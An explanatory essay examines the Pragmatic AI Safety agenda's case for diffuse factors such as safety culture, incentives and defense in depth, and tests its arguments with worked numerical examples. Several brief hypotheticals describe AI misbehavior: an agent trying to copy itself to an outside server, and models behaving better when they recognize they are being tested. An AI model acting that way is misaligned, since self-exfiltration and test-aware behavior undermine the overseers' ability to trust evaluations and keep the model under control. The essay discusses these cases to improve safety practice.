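# Safety culture and other diffuse factors in the Pragmatic AI Safety agenda

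## What is Pragmatic AI Safety, and what does it mean by diffuse factors?

*Pragmatic AI Safety* (PAIS) is a series of essays that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published online in May and June 2022. The name also refers to the research agenda in the essays, which aims to lower the chance that artificial intelligence permanently damages humanity's prospects. Much of the agenda is technical, but Hendrycks and Woodside also asked researchers to work on diffuse factors. These are conditions that no algorithm can fix by itself, such as how seriously engineers take safety, what a research field rewards, and how much money and computing power a safety team gets.

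Hendrycks was then in the last year of a computer science doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. He had already invented GELU, a small mathematical function that many large neural networks use. Woodside was a third-year undergraduate at Yale who had taken leave to work with him. Hendrycks went on to lead the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that ran many of the programs that followed.

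| Essay | Appeared | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *Introduction to Pragmatic AI Safety* | early May 2022 | The agenda and its three pillars |
| 2. *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field* | early May 2022 | How machine-learning research works |
| 3. *Complex Systems for AI Safety* | late May 2022 | Why safety depends on more than the AI model |
| 4. *Perform Tractable Research While Avoiding Capabilities Externalities* | late May 2022 | How to choose safety research that does not make AI more powerful |
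| 5. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* | June 2022 | Research problems and their bearing on existential risk |
| 6. Planned, without a title | no sign of publication | Advice on doing good research |

Hendrycks and Woodside originally planned the series as five essays, then split the third in two, making six in total. The series page still listed only five in April 2025, so they seem never to have published the last one.

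Hendrycks and Woodside posted the essays on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where many readers already took the danger from advanced AI seriously. The year before, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had presented a list of technical problems to a different audience, researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data. Hendrycks and Woodside explain in the fifth essay that the paper left out any full discussion of existential risk because much of the academic audience would not have been receptive. They then revisit many of those problems and give existential risk as the reason to work on them.

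It is hard to say how unreceptive the field was. When a reader brought up a 2016 survey, Woodside, who posts as ThomasW, replied that one of his remarks about researchers' attitudes was based mainly on Hendrycks's experience in the field. He added that more than 60 percent of the survey's respondents had rated the problem, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell framed it, a low present concern.

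A second attempt to reach academics came in June 2022, this time with existential risk in the title. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) restates much of the agenda for working researchers ("x-risk" is the common abbreviation for existential risk). Mantas Mazeika was at the University of Illinois, and Woodside commented on the draft. The introduction to the essays lists the paper as a supplement. The paper opens with the vocabulary that safety engineers use in other industries, then discusses how research today could influence future AI systems, and closes with the balance between making AI safer and making it more capable. An appendix contains the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire on which researchers explain how a given paper bears on existential risk. Woodside liked the sheet because it forces people to commit to a specific explanation. He wrote the essays for a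 similar reason, saying he wanted the ideas stated clearly enough for critics to attack them.

### What the agenda was meant to add

Hendrycks and Woodside saw two main kinds of AI safety research around them in 2022 and had a complaint about each.

One was mathematical theory, whose practitioners studied the risks of hypothetical future systems, sometimes starting from a machine far more intelligent than any person, and hoped for general results or even proofs. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this work had made little progress. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, is hard to describe in the exact and universal terms that theorists prefer. They also doubted that the field could take in many more people, since its practitioners had not yet agreed on which questions to pursue.

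The other kind of work was done at AI companies, where established safety teams had turned to experiments with deep-learning systems. Hendrycks and Woodside liked that it was concrete and produced results quickly, but they worried that it often made the systems more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of training a language model on people's preferences among its answers. These preferences cover tasks such as summarizing a text or writing code, and users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to satisfy them may just become smarter. This might not matter much if only a few teams did it, but a whole research community doing it in the name of safety could bring the danger sooner.

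They thought neither camp paid serious attention to organizations and incentives, and they offered PAIS as a complement to the existing work of both. When a reader asked about theoretical research, Woodside answered that some of it touched on the same problems, but that PAIS was about empirical machine learning.

The agenda rests on three pillars:

- **Machine-learning research precedents.** Researchers in the field break a distant goal into small problems, agree on a measure of success and then improve on one another's scores. Hendrycks and Woodside judged that this method had the best record of solving technical problems in AI, and they wanted safety researchers to use it.
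- **Minimal capabilities externalities.** A capabilities externality is an increase in an AI system's general ability that comes as a side effect of safety research. Safety researchers should measure this side effect and keep it as small as they can.
- **A sociotechnical view.** Preventing a catastrophe takes better incentives, safety culture and working procedures as well as technical research.

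The subject here is the sociotechnical pillar, though it depends on the other two. Hendrycks had already described the connection in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He wrote that, with machine-learning researchers, he would "try winning them over with interesting problems" and make safety work a source of prestige, rather than try to convert them with philosophical arguments. A larger community could make safety methods cheaper and their adoption more likely. It would also produce many small improvements that the few people motivated by existential risk could not produce alone. Under this plan, a technical paper both reports a result and helps make safety a normal thing for machine-learning researchers to work on.

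Hendrycks and Woodside also expected safety culture to outlast changes in machine learning methods, which regularly replace one another. They doubted that anyone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could have invented an algorithm still worth using in 2022. But such a person could have built a dataset, or trained students who became professors and trained students of their own.

### The vocabulary

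Hendrycks and Mazeika define an existential risk as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but they also discuss a world in which people have handed so much over to machines that they can no longer govern themselves, and one in which a powerful group permanently imposes its own values. In 2022, they noted that many people thought the probability was low, with some estimates in single-digit percentages for the next century.

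The permanence is what sets these risks apart. An airline industry can learn from a crash, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that an existential failure is intolerable even once. They therefore care about reliability well past the point at which most engineers would stop, and they count it in "nines". If *p* is the probability that things go well, the number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

so that 90 percent reliability is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. Each further nine cuts the probability of failure to a tenth of what it was. For someone who thinks in this way, a measure that prevents no particular accident but makes accidents in general somewhat less likely can be well worth having.

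A complex system has many interacting parts, and its behavior can't be worked out by examining each part separately. In *Complex Systems*, a chapter of his later textbook, Hendrycks describes both AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, and warns that interventions in such systems often have unintended side effects. Causes may also be circular. For example, a company may hurry because it fears a rival, which gives the rival a reason to hurry too.

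A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organizations, rules and incentives around it. Suppose a company installs a monitor to flag suspicious behavior by an AI model, but it raises so many false alarms that staff stop reading them, a problem safety engineers call alarm fatigue. Even if the monitor caught nearly everything when tested alone, the company would still miss a real warning. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore look for risk at several levels. An individual model may fail in unusual conditions, the organization that runs it may suffer from alarm fatigue or a poor safety culture, and governments may be caught in an arms race.

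Direct impact affects risk through a short, simple chain of causes. For example, a researcher finds a flaw that would let an attacker take control of a model, a colleague fixes it, and the attack no longer works. A diffuse factor changes the chance of many failures without being the identifiable cause of any one. Hendrycks and Mazeika also write of "systemic factors" and "indirect causes", and do not distinguish sharply between these terms.

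Smoking is a familiar example of the same pattern. Smokers get lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, but many never get it, and some people who get it have never smoked. A doctor usually cannot prove that a particular patient's tumor would not have appeared without cigarettes. Someone who required such proof in every case could wrongly conclude that smoking is harmless. Persuading people to quit saves lives, even though nobody can tell whose. Pressure to release a product early might affect an AI company in much the same way, making many different mistakes more likely even though each has a more immediate cause of its own.

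The comparison with smoking explains the idea better than it supports it. Researchers learned what smoking does by comparing deaths among very large numbers of smokers and nonsmokers. Nobody can compare existential catastrophes across many civilizations with different safety cultures. Evidence about diffuse factors in AI has to come from lesser accidents, other industries, or what people in the field say and do, and each of these bears only indirectly on the existential catastrophes that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to prevent.

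Hendrycks and Mazeika took PAIS's view of accidents from safety engineering, where they found it more fruitful to ask how various factors contributed to a failure than to search for a root cause. People still argue for this view. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 conference talk, a speaker who had modeled loss-of-control risks at the UK government's AI Security Institute went further, claiming that disasters never have a single root cause and that failures of process always come before the visible event. An argument about diffuse factors needs only the weaker claim that such failures often contribute.

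Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a way to see where a diffuse factor acts. They write the risk from a given source of danger as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

where the hazard is how severe and widespread the danger is, exposure is how far people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. Technical research often aims at one term. Work on an AI system's goals reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and making a system harder to fool reduces vulnerability. Improving the conditions around the system can lower all three together. They call the equation notional, however, and the multiplication signs indicate only that the terms interact. It gives no estimate of how much a better safety culture, say, would reduce the risk.

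Technical work can have diffuse effects as well as direct ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika's running example is anomaly detection, the design of software that detects when an AI system meets something unfamiliar or behaves strangely. A detector can have a direct impact by triggering a shutdown before a failure spreads. Work on detectors can also have diffuse effects. Better detectors can reduce alarm fatigue and make safety features cheaper to add, and research on them can make the whole field more aware of unforeseen dangers.

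The label "systemic safety" can cause a related confusion. In the fifth essay, it refers to a group of technical projects: machine learning for defense against cyberattacks, forecasting tools for political leaders, and AI systems that cooperate well. Hendrycks and Woodside thought these projects could improve the systemic factors behind existential risk, but building a better malware detector does not by itself change how an AI company makes decisions.

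Safety culture is the factor that Hendrycks and Mazeika emphasize most. They define it as the attitudes and beliefs of a system's creators towards safety. A slightly wider definition is more useful: the shared attitudes, beliefs and habits towards safety in an organization or a field. It includes habits because attitudes protect nobody unless they affect someone's work. It also covers both organizations and fields, which are rather different. An AI company has managers who can change procedures and dismiss people who ignore them, whereas machine learning as a field has no one in charge, and its habits spread through teachers, conferences, prizes and hiring. PAIS covers both, and changing one does not necessarily change the other.

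## Why should safety work not have to show a direct effect on risk?

Someone who spends a year trying to change a research field's habits cannot name the accident that the work will prevent. This was a handicap in 2022, because people worried about advanced AI often wanted a short explanation of how a project's success would lead to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Hendrycks and Woodside argue against this demand in their third essay. They regard "How does this directly reduce x-risk" as a well-intentioned question that leaves out too many causes. Hendrycks and Mazeika also call it simplistic to require that all safety work reduce risk directly.

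The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes.
2. Root-cause analysis, which works backwards from an accident along a single chain, misses causes that are remote or circular.
3. People who ask of every project how it directly reduces existential risk make the same mistake in advance, and so filter out important work.
4. Nobody can run a trial on existential catastrophe, so nobody can measure which indirect work matters most.
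5. Researchers should therefore choose factors that have proved useful in other high-risk fields.

### Testing the steps

Accidents have many causes, but that alone does not show that safety work should target the remote ones. If a disaster needs five conditions at once, removing any one of them prevents it, and the easiest to remove may be a technical flaw that leads directly to the disaster. A seat belt can save a driver no matter how many things led to the crash. The case for working on remote causes is stronger when they contribute to many different disasters, or to disasters that nobody can foresee.

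Hendrycks and Woodside think AI failures will be hard to foresee. One of the maxims they take from *The Systems Bible*, a 1975 book about how large systems go wrong, is that people can't ordinarily predict how a complex system will fail by looking at its structure. If so, a researcher may not know which flaw to fix, but could still make a company better at finding and fixing flaws. Hendrycks has kept to this view. In the *Conclusion* to his textbook's chapter on complex systems, he describes AI safety as a "wicked problem" that needs continuing effort, rather than a mathematical puzzle that someone could solve once and for all.

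Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions because its filter was out of date and missed the request. The team hadn't updated the filter because it had lost its computing time to a product launch, which the company had rushed because a rival had just announced one. An investigator who looks only at the filter will recommend a better filter, but tracing the root causes further back may lead to a cycle in which each company rushes because the other does.

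This is a good reason not to insist on a single chain, though an analyst could draw a diagram with branches and loops and still ask where a project fits. Root-cause analysis explains an accident that has already happened, whereas a funder who asks about direct impact wants a forecast. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat the two as the same error because both reason backwards from a failure. The comparison seems fair when the funder accepts only short chains, but less fair when the funder just wants a plausible account.

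A funder who required a direct effect on risk would turn away useful work. Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of building the community of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Recruiting them prevents no catastrophe by itself, but without it safety research would have far less money and fewer researchers. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, has complained that the AI safety community made predictable mistakes by ignoring structural causes of risk. He says, for instance, that it was too optimistic about companies putting safety ahead of competition. But he adds that foreseeing such problems is not enough to stop them, because they result from social dilemmas in which each party has reason to carry on.

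Hendrycks and Woodside say that researchers still need to understand the causal links between their work and its effect, however long or tangled these are. Accordingly, the X-Risk Sheet includes one question about a paper's direct effects and another about its diffuse ones. The disagreement is therefore over how long and how loose an acceptable causal explanation can be.

Other researchers have since asked for a clearer link between research and reduced risk. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges people who study what happens inside neural networks to work directly on problems "on the critical path to AGI going well" and to measure their progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that stand in for the real problem. A LessWrong commenter was skeptical of planning research this way, arguing that the most important breakthroughs come from open-ended curiosity and that their effects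 are nearly impossible to foresee. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance what impact their work would have. That may be true of Newton, but it doesn't help a funder choose ten proposals out of fifty, and such examples leave out all the curious people whose work led nowhere.

Hendrycks and Woodside concede that nobody can count existential catastrophes the way researchers counted deaths among smokers. This is equally true of direct work, since nobody can run a trial to find out whether a new training method prevents extinction. The advantage of direct work is that its immediate effects are easier to verify. It is much easier to check that a detector detects deception than that a workshop changed a field's attitudes.

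Hendrycks and Woodside also advise borrowing from other industries. They prefer to ask what has worked across many dangerous technologies rather than compare AI to a single one, such as a rocket or a power plant, since a lesson from one example may not carry over. The value of this advice depends on the record in those industries, which a later section examines, and on how closely they resemble AI. *Complex systems are hard to control*, a 2023 essay, gives a reason to doubt the resemblance. It describes neural networks as complex adaptive systems and argues that the usual engineering tools, such as modularity and redundancy, do not address the control problems that adaptation creates. PAIS uses the complexity of AI as a reason to look beyond single causes, but that complexity also makes it less certain that methods from chemical plants will work. Other industries also learned from repeated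 accidents, and critics object that AI may not allow a second try.

The argument therefore supports only a rule against rejecting a project merely because its link to safety is indirect. The rule doesn't help in choosing which projects to support, since plenty of useless work also has an indirect link to safety.

### The cost of neglecting a factor

Hendrycks and Woodside give another reason for working on many factors at once. They expect the safety of AI to depend on variables that multiply. In the fourth essay, they apply this idea to a researcher's output, which depends on time, drive, computing power, collaborators and taste, so a brilliant researcher with no time produces nothing. For AI as a whole, their variables include the quality of the technical solution, its cost, the safety culture of the lab that builds AGI, and whether someone else builds an unsafe version.

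The essays put no numbers on these variables. As an illustration, suppose that a good outcome needs four conditions, with these chances of holding: a technical method works (0.9), it is cheap enough to use (0.5), the leading company cares enough to use it (0.2), and no rival releases something dangerous first (0.8). If each chance already assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of success is

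0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.072

or about 7 percent. An improvement of 0.1 has very different effects depending on where it goes:

| Factor improved | Chance of success afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Company cares: 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| Cheap enough: 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.086 | 0.014 |
| No dangerous rival: 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| Method works: 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.080 | 0.008 |

Improving the weakest factor helps 4.5 times as much as improving the strongest by the same amount. If the weakest stays at 0.2, the chance of success cannot exceed 0.2, even if the other three factors rise to 1. This is the sound part of the case against relying entirely on a technical solution.

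Hendrycks and Woodside go further and conclude that people must push on all the factors simultaneously, but that doesn't follow from the model. Suppose a funder can afford four improvements of 0.1, each at the same price. Spreading them evenly over the four factors gives a chance of 0.162, while spending all four on the weakest gives 0.216. The best plan spends nothing on the two stronger factors. It raises the weakest to 0.5, then divides what is left between the two factors now at 0.5, for a chance of about 0.218.

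If making a company care cost more than 4.5 times as much as perfecting the technical method, the funder would get more for the money from the method. The ranking also depends entirely on the numbers used. If the 0.9 and the 0.2 were swapped, the same arithmetic would favor technical research for everybody.

Hendrycks and Woodside also say that neglecting the other factors is essentially setting them to zero. This exaggerates the effect of neglect. A factor that safety researchers ignore still has whatever value other people's work gives it, and some factors may do tolerably well without safety researchers' attention. For example, companies have their own reasons to make a safety method cheap.

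The essay then adds that work on many factors can provide defense in depth, which has a different structure. Under defense in depth, an organization stacks several protections so that if one fails, another may hold. Here the chances of failure multiply. Three layers that each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, all fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent of the time. Without one of the layers the figure is 1 percent. That is ten times worse, a loss of one "nine" of reliability, but nowhere near certain failure. In the multiplicative model a factor at zero ruins everything, while in the layered model a missing layer leaves the others in place.

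The models can also imply different priorities for improvement. Suppose three layers fail 50, 10 and 10 percent of the time, so all three fail together 0.5 percent of the time. Cutting the weak layer's failure rate by five points lowers that figure to 0.45 percent, while cutting a strong layer's rate by five points lowers it to 0.25 percent. In this model, each point of improvement helps more in a strong layer, though going from 10 percent to 5 is probably harder than going from 50 to 45. To estimate how much harm neglecting a factor would do, we therefore need to know whether a good outcome requires that factor or merely has it as a backup. The essay does not sort its factors this way.

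Layers seldom fail independently, which gives PAIS a better argument than the one it makes. Suppose half of each layer's failures have one shared cause, such as managers who switch everything off during a rushed launch. Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time, but all three now fail together at least 5 percent of the time, fifty times as often as if they failed independently. Adding another layer would not prevent these joint failures if the same managers could switch it off too. A poor safety culture looks like this sort of shared cause, and testing the layers one at a time would not reveal it.

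Technical methods may share weaknesses, since a model that is good at deceiving people might defeat several of them at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether methods for aligning AI fail separately or together. The paper favors defense in depth, which means layering several methods, because no single technique guarantees enough safety. It notes that OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core principles. For a company that relies on layers, the overlap between their failures may matter more than the number of layers.

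### Spreading the bets

Hendrycks and Woodside argue that the safety community should pursue several lines of research, much as investors hold a portfolio. An individual may do best to specialize in the most promising one, but if everyone makes the same choice and it fails, the whole community fails.

A commenter who works on interpretability objected to the analogy with investing. Investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of possible results around the average, and they accept a lower expected return in exchange. People trying to prevent a catastrophe have no reason to make that trade. Suppose one project is sure to cut the risk by 2 percentage points, while another has an even chance of cutting it by 5 points or doing nothing. A cautious investor might prefer the first. But an even chance of a 5-point cut is a 2.5-point cut in the probability of catastrophe, so the second project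 is better.

The analogy fails because of this objection, but the commenter also saw other reasons to diversify. One is diminishing returns. Suppose that *n* researchers in the best area reduce risk by 3√*n* units and *n* researchers in the second-best area reduce it by 2√*n*. Ten researchers in the best area reduce risk by about 9.5 units, whereas seven there and three in the other reduce it by about 11.4. The split has the higher expected risk reduction, so it is better even if variance doesn't matter. Another reason is the value of information, because a few researchers in a neglected area can find out whether it deserves more researchers.

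Returns may not diminish at first, though. The commenter thought it very hard to do research when almost nobody else works in the area, so the second and third person might each add more than the first. It is also possible that alignment research reduces risk only when it is fully mature, in which case five half-finished lines of work would be worth nothing and it would be right to put all effort into the most promising one. People's talents matter too, and this commenter was much more productive at interpretability than at anything else. The commenter concluded that a diverse portfolio is probably good for the information it provides, but that this is far from obvious.

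As a historical example, Hendrycks and Woodside say the safety community long put a very large share of its effort into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, because that seemed most relevant to future AI agents. This left few people to study the other kinds of deep learning that produced large language models. AI companies now use reinforcement learning heavily to train those models, so the early researchers were less wrong about where AI was heading than they seemed in 2022. If anything, this makes it a better example of why a field should pursue several lines of research, since the favored approach changed twice.

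### Reductionism

The third essay's central lesson is that reductionism, the habit of explaining a system by its parts, is not enough. One commenter called this wrong, arguing that the essay assumes anyone who takes a system apart must put it back together with linear equations, in which effects add up. The commenter argued that scientists can also use statistics and partial differential equations, and can repeatedly recalculate a system's state as its parts affect one another.

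Models of epidemics are one of the commenter's examples. In the simplest kind, the modeler divides *N* people into those who can still catch the disease (*S*), those who have it (*I*) and those who have recovered. The number of new infections each day is roughly

β × *S* × *I* / *N*

where β measures how easily the disease spreads. Infections breed more infections until there are too few people left to catch the disease. The result is a feedback loop with a sudden rise and fall, and the modeler gets it from three groups and a couple of rules.

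The objection holds against the essay's broad wording but matters less for its practical advice, which needs only the weaker claim that people go wrong when they study each part alone and add up the results. The commenter also complained that Hendrycks and Woodside themselves break the research community into bulleted lists of separate factors, which is the sort of analysis they warn about. That complaint is harder to answer, though the commenter conceded that the lists were about the best anyone could do. An epidemiologist can estimate β from case counts, but PAIS has no comparable figure for, say, how quickly concern about safety spreads between laboratories, so its account of nonlinear causes remains descriptive.

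Others have questioned whether complex-systems thinking is productive. In the dialogue *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (Ammann, 2023), one speaker starts from a strong suspicion that it is "usually a trap." Hendrycks and Woodside say that the field makes predictions as well as explaining things after the fact. Their best example is another maxim from *The Systems Bible*, that the parts of a system come to pursue goals of their own. They see it as an early version of a worry AI researchers reached decades later, that training might produce a model with an internal goal different from the one its designers intended. The two ideas are strikingly similar, but the maxim can't be used to predict which systems will do this or when, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

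### Drift, and what would count as failure

Hendrycks and Woodside qualify their advice with a warning that research can drift from its purpose more easily when the two are less directly connected. They think this is most likely when researchers care less about the original goal, and they fear that even those who began with existential risk in mind may end up pursuing a proxy for it. For instance, a reliability benchmark meant to make engineers think about rare disasters might become just another test on which they try to score highly.

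To keep the field's work from drifting away from existential risk, the Pragmatic AI Safety agenda relies on researchers and grantmakers who care about that risk to maintain the field. This is in tension with its plan to attract large numbers of machine-learning researchers with interesting problems, whether or not they share the concern. The more the plan succeeds, the smaller the share of people who would notice the drift. The people judging whether projects are still relevant may also have founded or funded them.

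People who justify safety work by its indirect effects would need some way to tell when a project has failed. Suppose someone claims that a workshop slightly improved the safety culture of machine learning and thereby slightly lowered existential risk. If no catastrophe follows, the claim appears to hold. If one does follow, its defender could say that the workshop lowered the odds and humanity was unlucky. Hendrycks and Mazeika's guidance for the X-Risk Sheet suggests that authors consider saying what would change their minds. This is a good idea, but it is optional and appears under the general questions. The question on diffuse effects covers only which contributing factors the work affects, so an author can answer it with just "safety culture".

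A better test would split the claim into causal steps and specify what failure would look like at each. For example, a course on AI safety fails at the first step if its graduates go on to do the same work as similar people who never took it. It fails at a later step if graduates join safety teams but those teams have no more influence than before over what companies release. The organizers could write down these outcomes, and the comparison they intend to make, before the course begins. The last step, from better company decisions to a lower chance of existential catastrophe, would still rest on argument and on analogy with other industries. But a project that fails at an early step can't be credited with a diffuse benefit through that route, however plausible the remaining steps are.

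Such a test should also allow for harm, because a diffuse effect can increase risk as well as reduce it. For example, a course could teach people skills that they then use to make AI more powerful. One participant in an online discussion of alignment research was confused about whether work on evaluating AI models, and almost all work on governance, was good, bad or neutral overall.

A student named Kay summarized the essay in *SERI MATS*, a set of notes for a research training program in which Hendrycks was a mentor. Kay agreed that safety culture matters, but thought that Hendrycks and Woodside relied too much on the authority of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and wanted at least a poll of experts or some other data. Kay also doubted that safety culture was distinct from other factors on their list, such as the size of a safety team and its share of the computing budget. Suppose a company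 doubles the safety team's share and has fewer accidents. The improvement can be attributed to safety culture if that share counts as part of it, but otherwise the culture may have had no effect.

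## Which factors are on the list, and how were they to be improved?

Safety culture is one of fourteen sociotechnical factors in the third essay. Hendrycks and Woodside compiled them from the work of several scholars of accidents, including Leveson, the sociologist Charles Perrow and the political scientist Todd La Porte. The essay presents the factors as one bulleted list, but they fall fairly easily into groups.

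| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Pressures | Pressure to deliver quickly; competition from others who may have lower safety standards; social pressure from the public and from powerful people |
| Rules and incentives | Laws and internal policies; what an organization rewards and punishes |
| Safety resources | The safety team's budget and computing power; its size |
| Engineering and operating practice | Alarm fatigue; cuts in inspection and maintenance; lack of defense in depth; lack of redundancy; lack of fail-safes; the cost of safety features |
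| Safety culture | The general attitude towards safety in an organization or field |

Pressures change how people act on what they already know. An engineer who would normally spend two weeks investigating a strange test result may give it a day if the launch is on Friday, and competition can force such a deadline on a company whose managers would rather wait. When Microsoft launched an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a race had begun and that the company would move fast. Another Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. Within weeks the search engine's chatbot had threatened users. Nobody can show that a slower launch would have prevented this, and the effects of diffuse factors are usually hard to prove for the same reason.

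Rules that bind every company can relieve competitive pressure, because they remove the advantage of skimping on safety. Incentives affect whether people report problems. Suppose an engineer's bonus depends on shipping a model on time, and in the last week she notices that it behaves better when it seems to recognize a test. She may lose the bonus if she speaks up, so she has a reason to keep quiet. In a research field the rewards are publications and jobs, and Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether people earn them for making AI safer even when they don't make it more capable.

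How well rules work also depends on attitudes. *Safety culture for AI is important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that companies that care about safety can use audits and standards to improve, while those that don't turn most safety measures into box-ticking, much as some car companies cheated on emissions tests.

Resources limit what a safety team can find out. For example, without enough computing power to run experiments on large models, a team can only guess whether a flaw gets worse as models grow. Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider whether a lab has a safety team at all. In 2022 they noted that Google Brain, then one of the leading AI labs, had no safety research team. Hendrycks later suggested, as a rule of thumb, that at least 30 percent of a lab's research scientists should work on safety.

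The largest group of factors covers engineering and day-to-day operation. Redundancy means having a second component that does much the same job as the first, such as two monitors watching one model. Defense in depth means combining different kinds of protection. A fail-safe limits the damage when something goes wrong. For example, an AI agent might stop and call a person when it meets an unfamiliar situation. Hendrycks and Woodside thought inspection and maintenance were perhaps less relevant to a future danger, but they worried that people who didn't watch AI's abilities closely could miss new ones.

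Whether developers use a safety feature depends on how much it reduces performance and adds to expenses. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it so that it becomes harder to fool. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that this also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs and much more expensive to train. As a result, most image classifiers in real use are trained without it. A researcher who halves the accuracy loss and added expense may do more for safety than one who makes the defense slightly stronger.

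### Wider factors, and a growing list

Hendrycks and Woodside add four factors for society as a whole. People need better epistemics, meaning better ways of forming beliefs, so that they don't ignore warning signs. They need to act early against tail risks, which are unlikely but very severe. Widening their moral circle, so that they take the interests of more beings into account, would give them more reason to care about future generations, though Hendrycks and Woodside concede that nobody needs a wider moral circle to want to avoid their own death. Society should also keep malevolent people out of power. The four factors interact, since early warnings may do little good if a psychopath receives them.

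These goals seem reasonable, but they are much harder to act on than a safety team's budget. The essay says little about how a safety researcher could widen the public's moral circle or keep a particular kind of person out of office.

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the first of these factors to organizations and call it leadership epistemics, meaning how aware, prudent or wise the leaders are, or how well the organization thinks as a whole. They also add several principles of safe design. Under least privilege, for instance, an AI agent that books travel gets access to a calendar and a payment card but not to the company's source code. Separation of duties would stop any one person or agent from controlling the whole system. Loose coupling keeps the parts of a system from depending on one another so tightly that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

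Their list of indirect factors had grown to 28 by the time they wrote guidance for the X-Risk Sheet, and it included certification, documentation, audits and whistleblowers. The list is useful as a checklist but weak as a theory of what matters, because it covers almost anything a careful organization does. They rank safety culture first on the basis of a remark by Leveson in slides from a 2020 workshop, and nobody had tested her claim on AI.

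### The layers around the machine

To show how the factors affect one another, Hendrycks and Woodside use a diagram by Leveson, and Hendrycks and Mazeika include a simplified version of it. The bottom layer is the operating process, which consists of the machine, its sensors and controls, and the people who run it. The layers above it are, in ascending order, the managers of day-to-day operations, the company's senior management, regulators and other outside bodies such as insurers and courts, and the legislature. Arrows show laws, policies, budgets and work instructions passing down through the layers, and incident reports, audits and requests for changes passing up.

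Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Each layer must keep the one below it within safe limits, which requires accurate information about what is happening there. An accident can therefore occur even when no part has broken.

Suppose an AI company has a rule against releasing any model that can break into well-defended computer networks. A testing team finds that a new model cannot do this and tells the executives. Engineers then give the model better tools for operating a computer, and with them it can break into such networks. Nobody repeats the test, because nobody thinks of this as a new model, and the executives approve the release based on a report that was accurate when the team wrote it. The company has released a model that the rule was meant to stop, even though everyone followed procedure.

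An investigator using Leveson's diagram would notice a missing arrow, since nothing required the engineers to tell the testers about the new tools. Someone looking for a root cause might instead blame the engineers. Many of the fourteen factors can be shown on the diagram as damaged arrows. Alarm fatigue and retaliation against whistleblowers stop information from reaching people higher up. Pressure to deliver weakens the rules sent down, because managers who badly want a launch will interpret them loosely.

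In 2022 the upper layers hardly existed for AI, since no country had a law aimed at the most capable models. Companies mostly had to set their own limits. The diagram makes this gap easy to see, but it contains no quantities, so a company can't use it to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on testers or auditors.

### Five habits for an AI company

The third essay lists five habits for improving safety culture itself. They come from research on high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technologies with very few serious accidents. La Porte and others began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants in the 1980s. In 1999 the organizational scholars Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarized what such organizations had in common, and the essay's five headings are nearly identical to theirs.

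**Preoccupation with failure** means studying small failures and near misses, and looking for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. Suppose an AI agent in a test tries to copy itself to an outside server and a permission setting blocks it. A company preoccupied with failure would investigate why the agent tried this and check which of its other machines lack the setting, rather than only recording that the setting worked.

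**Reluctance to simplify** means distrusting the first neat explanation. A model might refuse every dangerous request in a test because its safety training worked, because the requests were worded like the examples in its training data, or because it detected the test. A company with this habit would check the last two explanations before telling its executives that the model was safe.

**Sensitivity to operations** means watching closely what a system is doing. OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying up the code, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the training encouraged what it should have discouraged. Nobody stopped the run overnight, and by morning the model was producing hateful and sexually explicit text. No one came to harm, but someone reading samples of the output during the night would probably have caught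 the mistake within minutes.

**Commitment to resilience** means preparing to recover from problems that nobody foresaw. An AI company might make sure it can withdraw a model within an hour and move its customers back to an older one, then rehearse this with staff who don't know what will go wrong. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention teams that practice handling surprises and improvising solutions.

**Flexible structure** (the essay's term is "under-specification of organizational structures") lets information move outside the fixed reporting chain. A junior engineer who sees something alarming in the logs could take it to the person deciding on the launch without convincing three managers first. Weick and Sutcliffe later replaced this habit with deference to expertise, under which decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Hendrycks and Mazeika also include a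 version of deference to expertise.

Good people do not necessarily make a high-reliability organization. *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard*, a LessWrong post on how AI developers would need to work, describes its writer's conversation with someone who thought Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, would be adequate for developing AGI safely. The writer did not consider Lightcone a high-reliability organization at all, and saw high reliability as a particular kind of culture, worth the investment when a single failure could be catastrophic.

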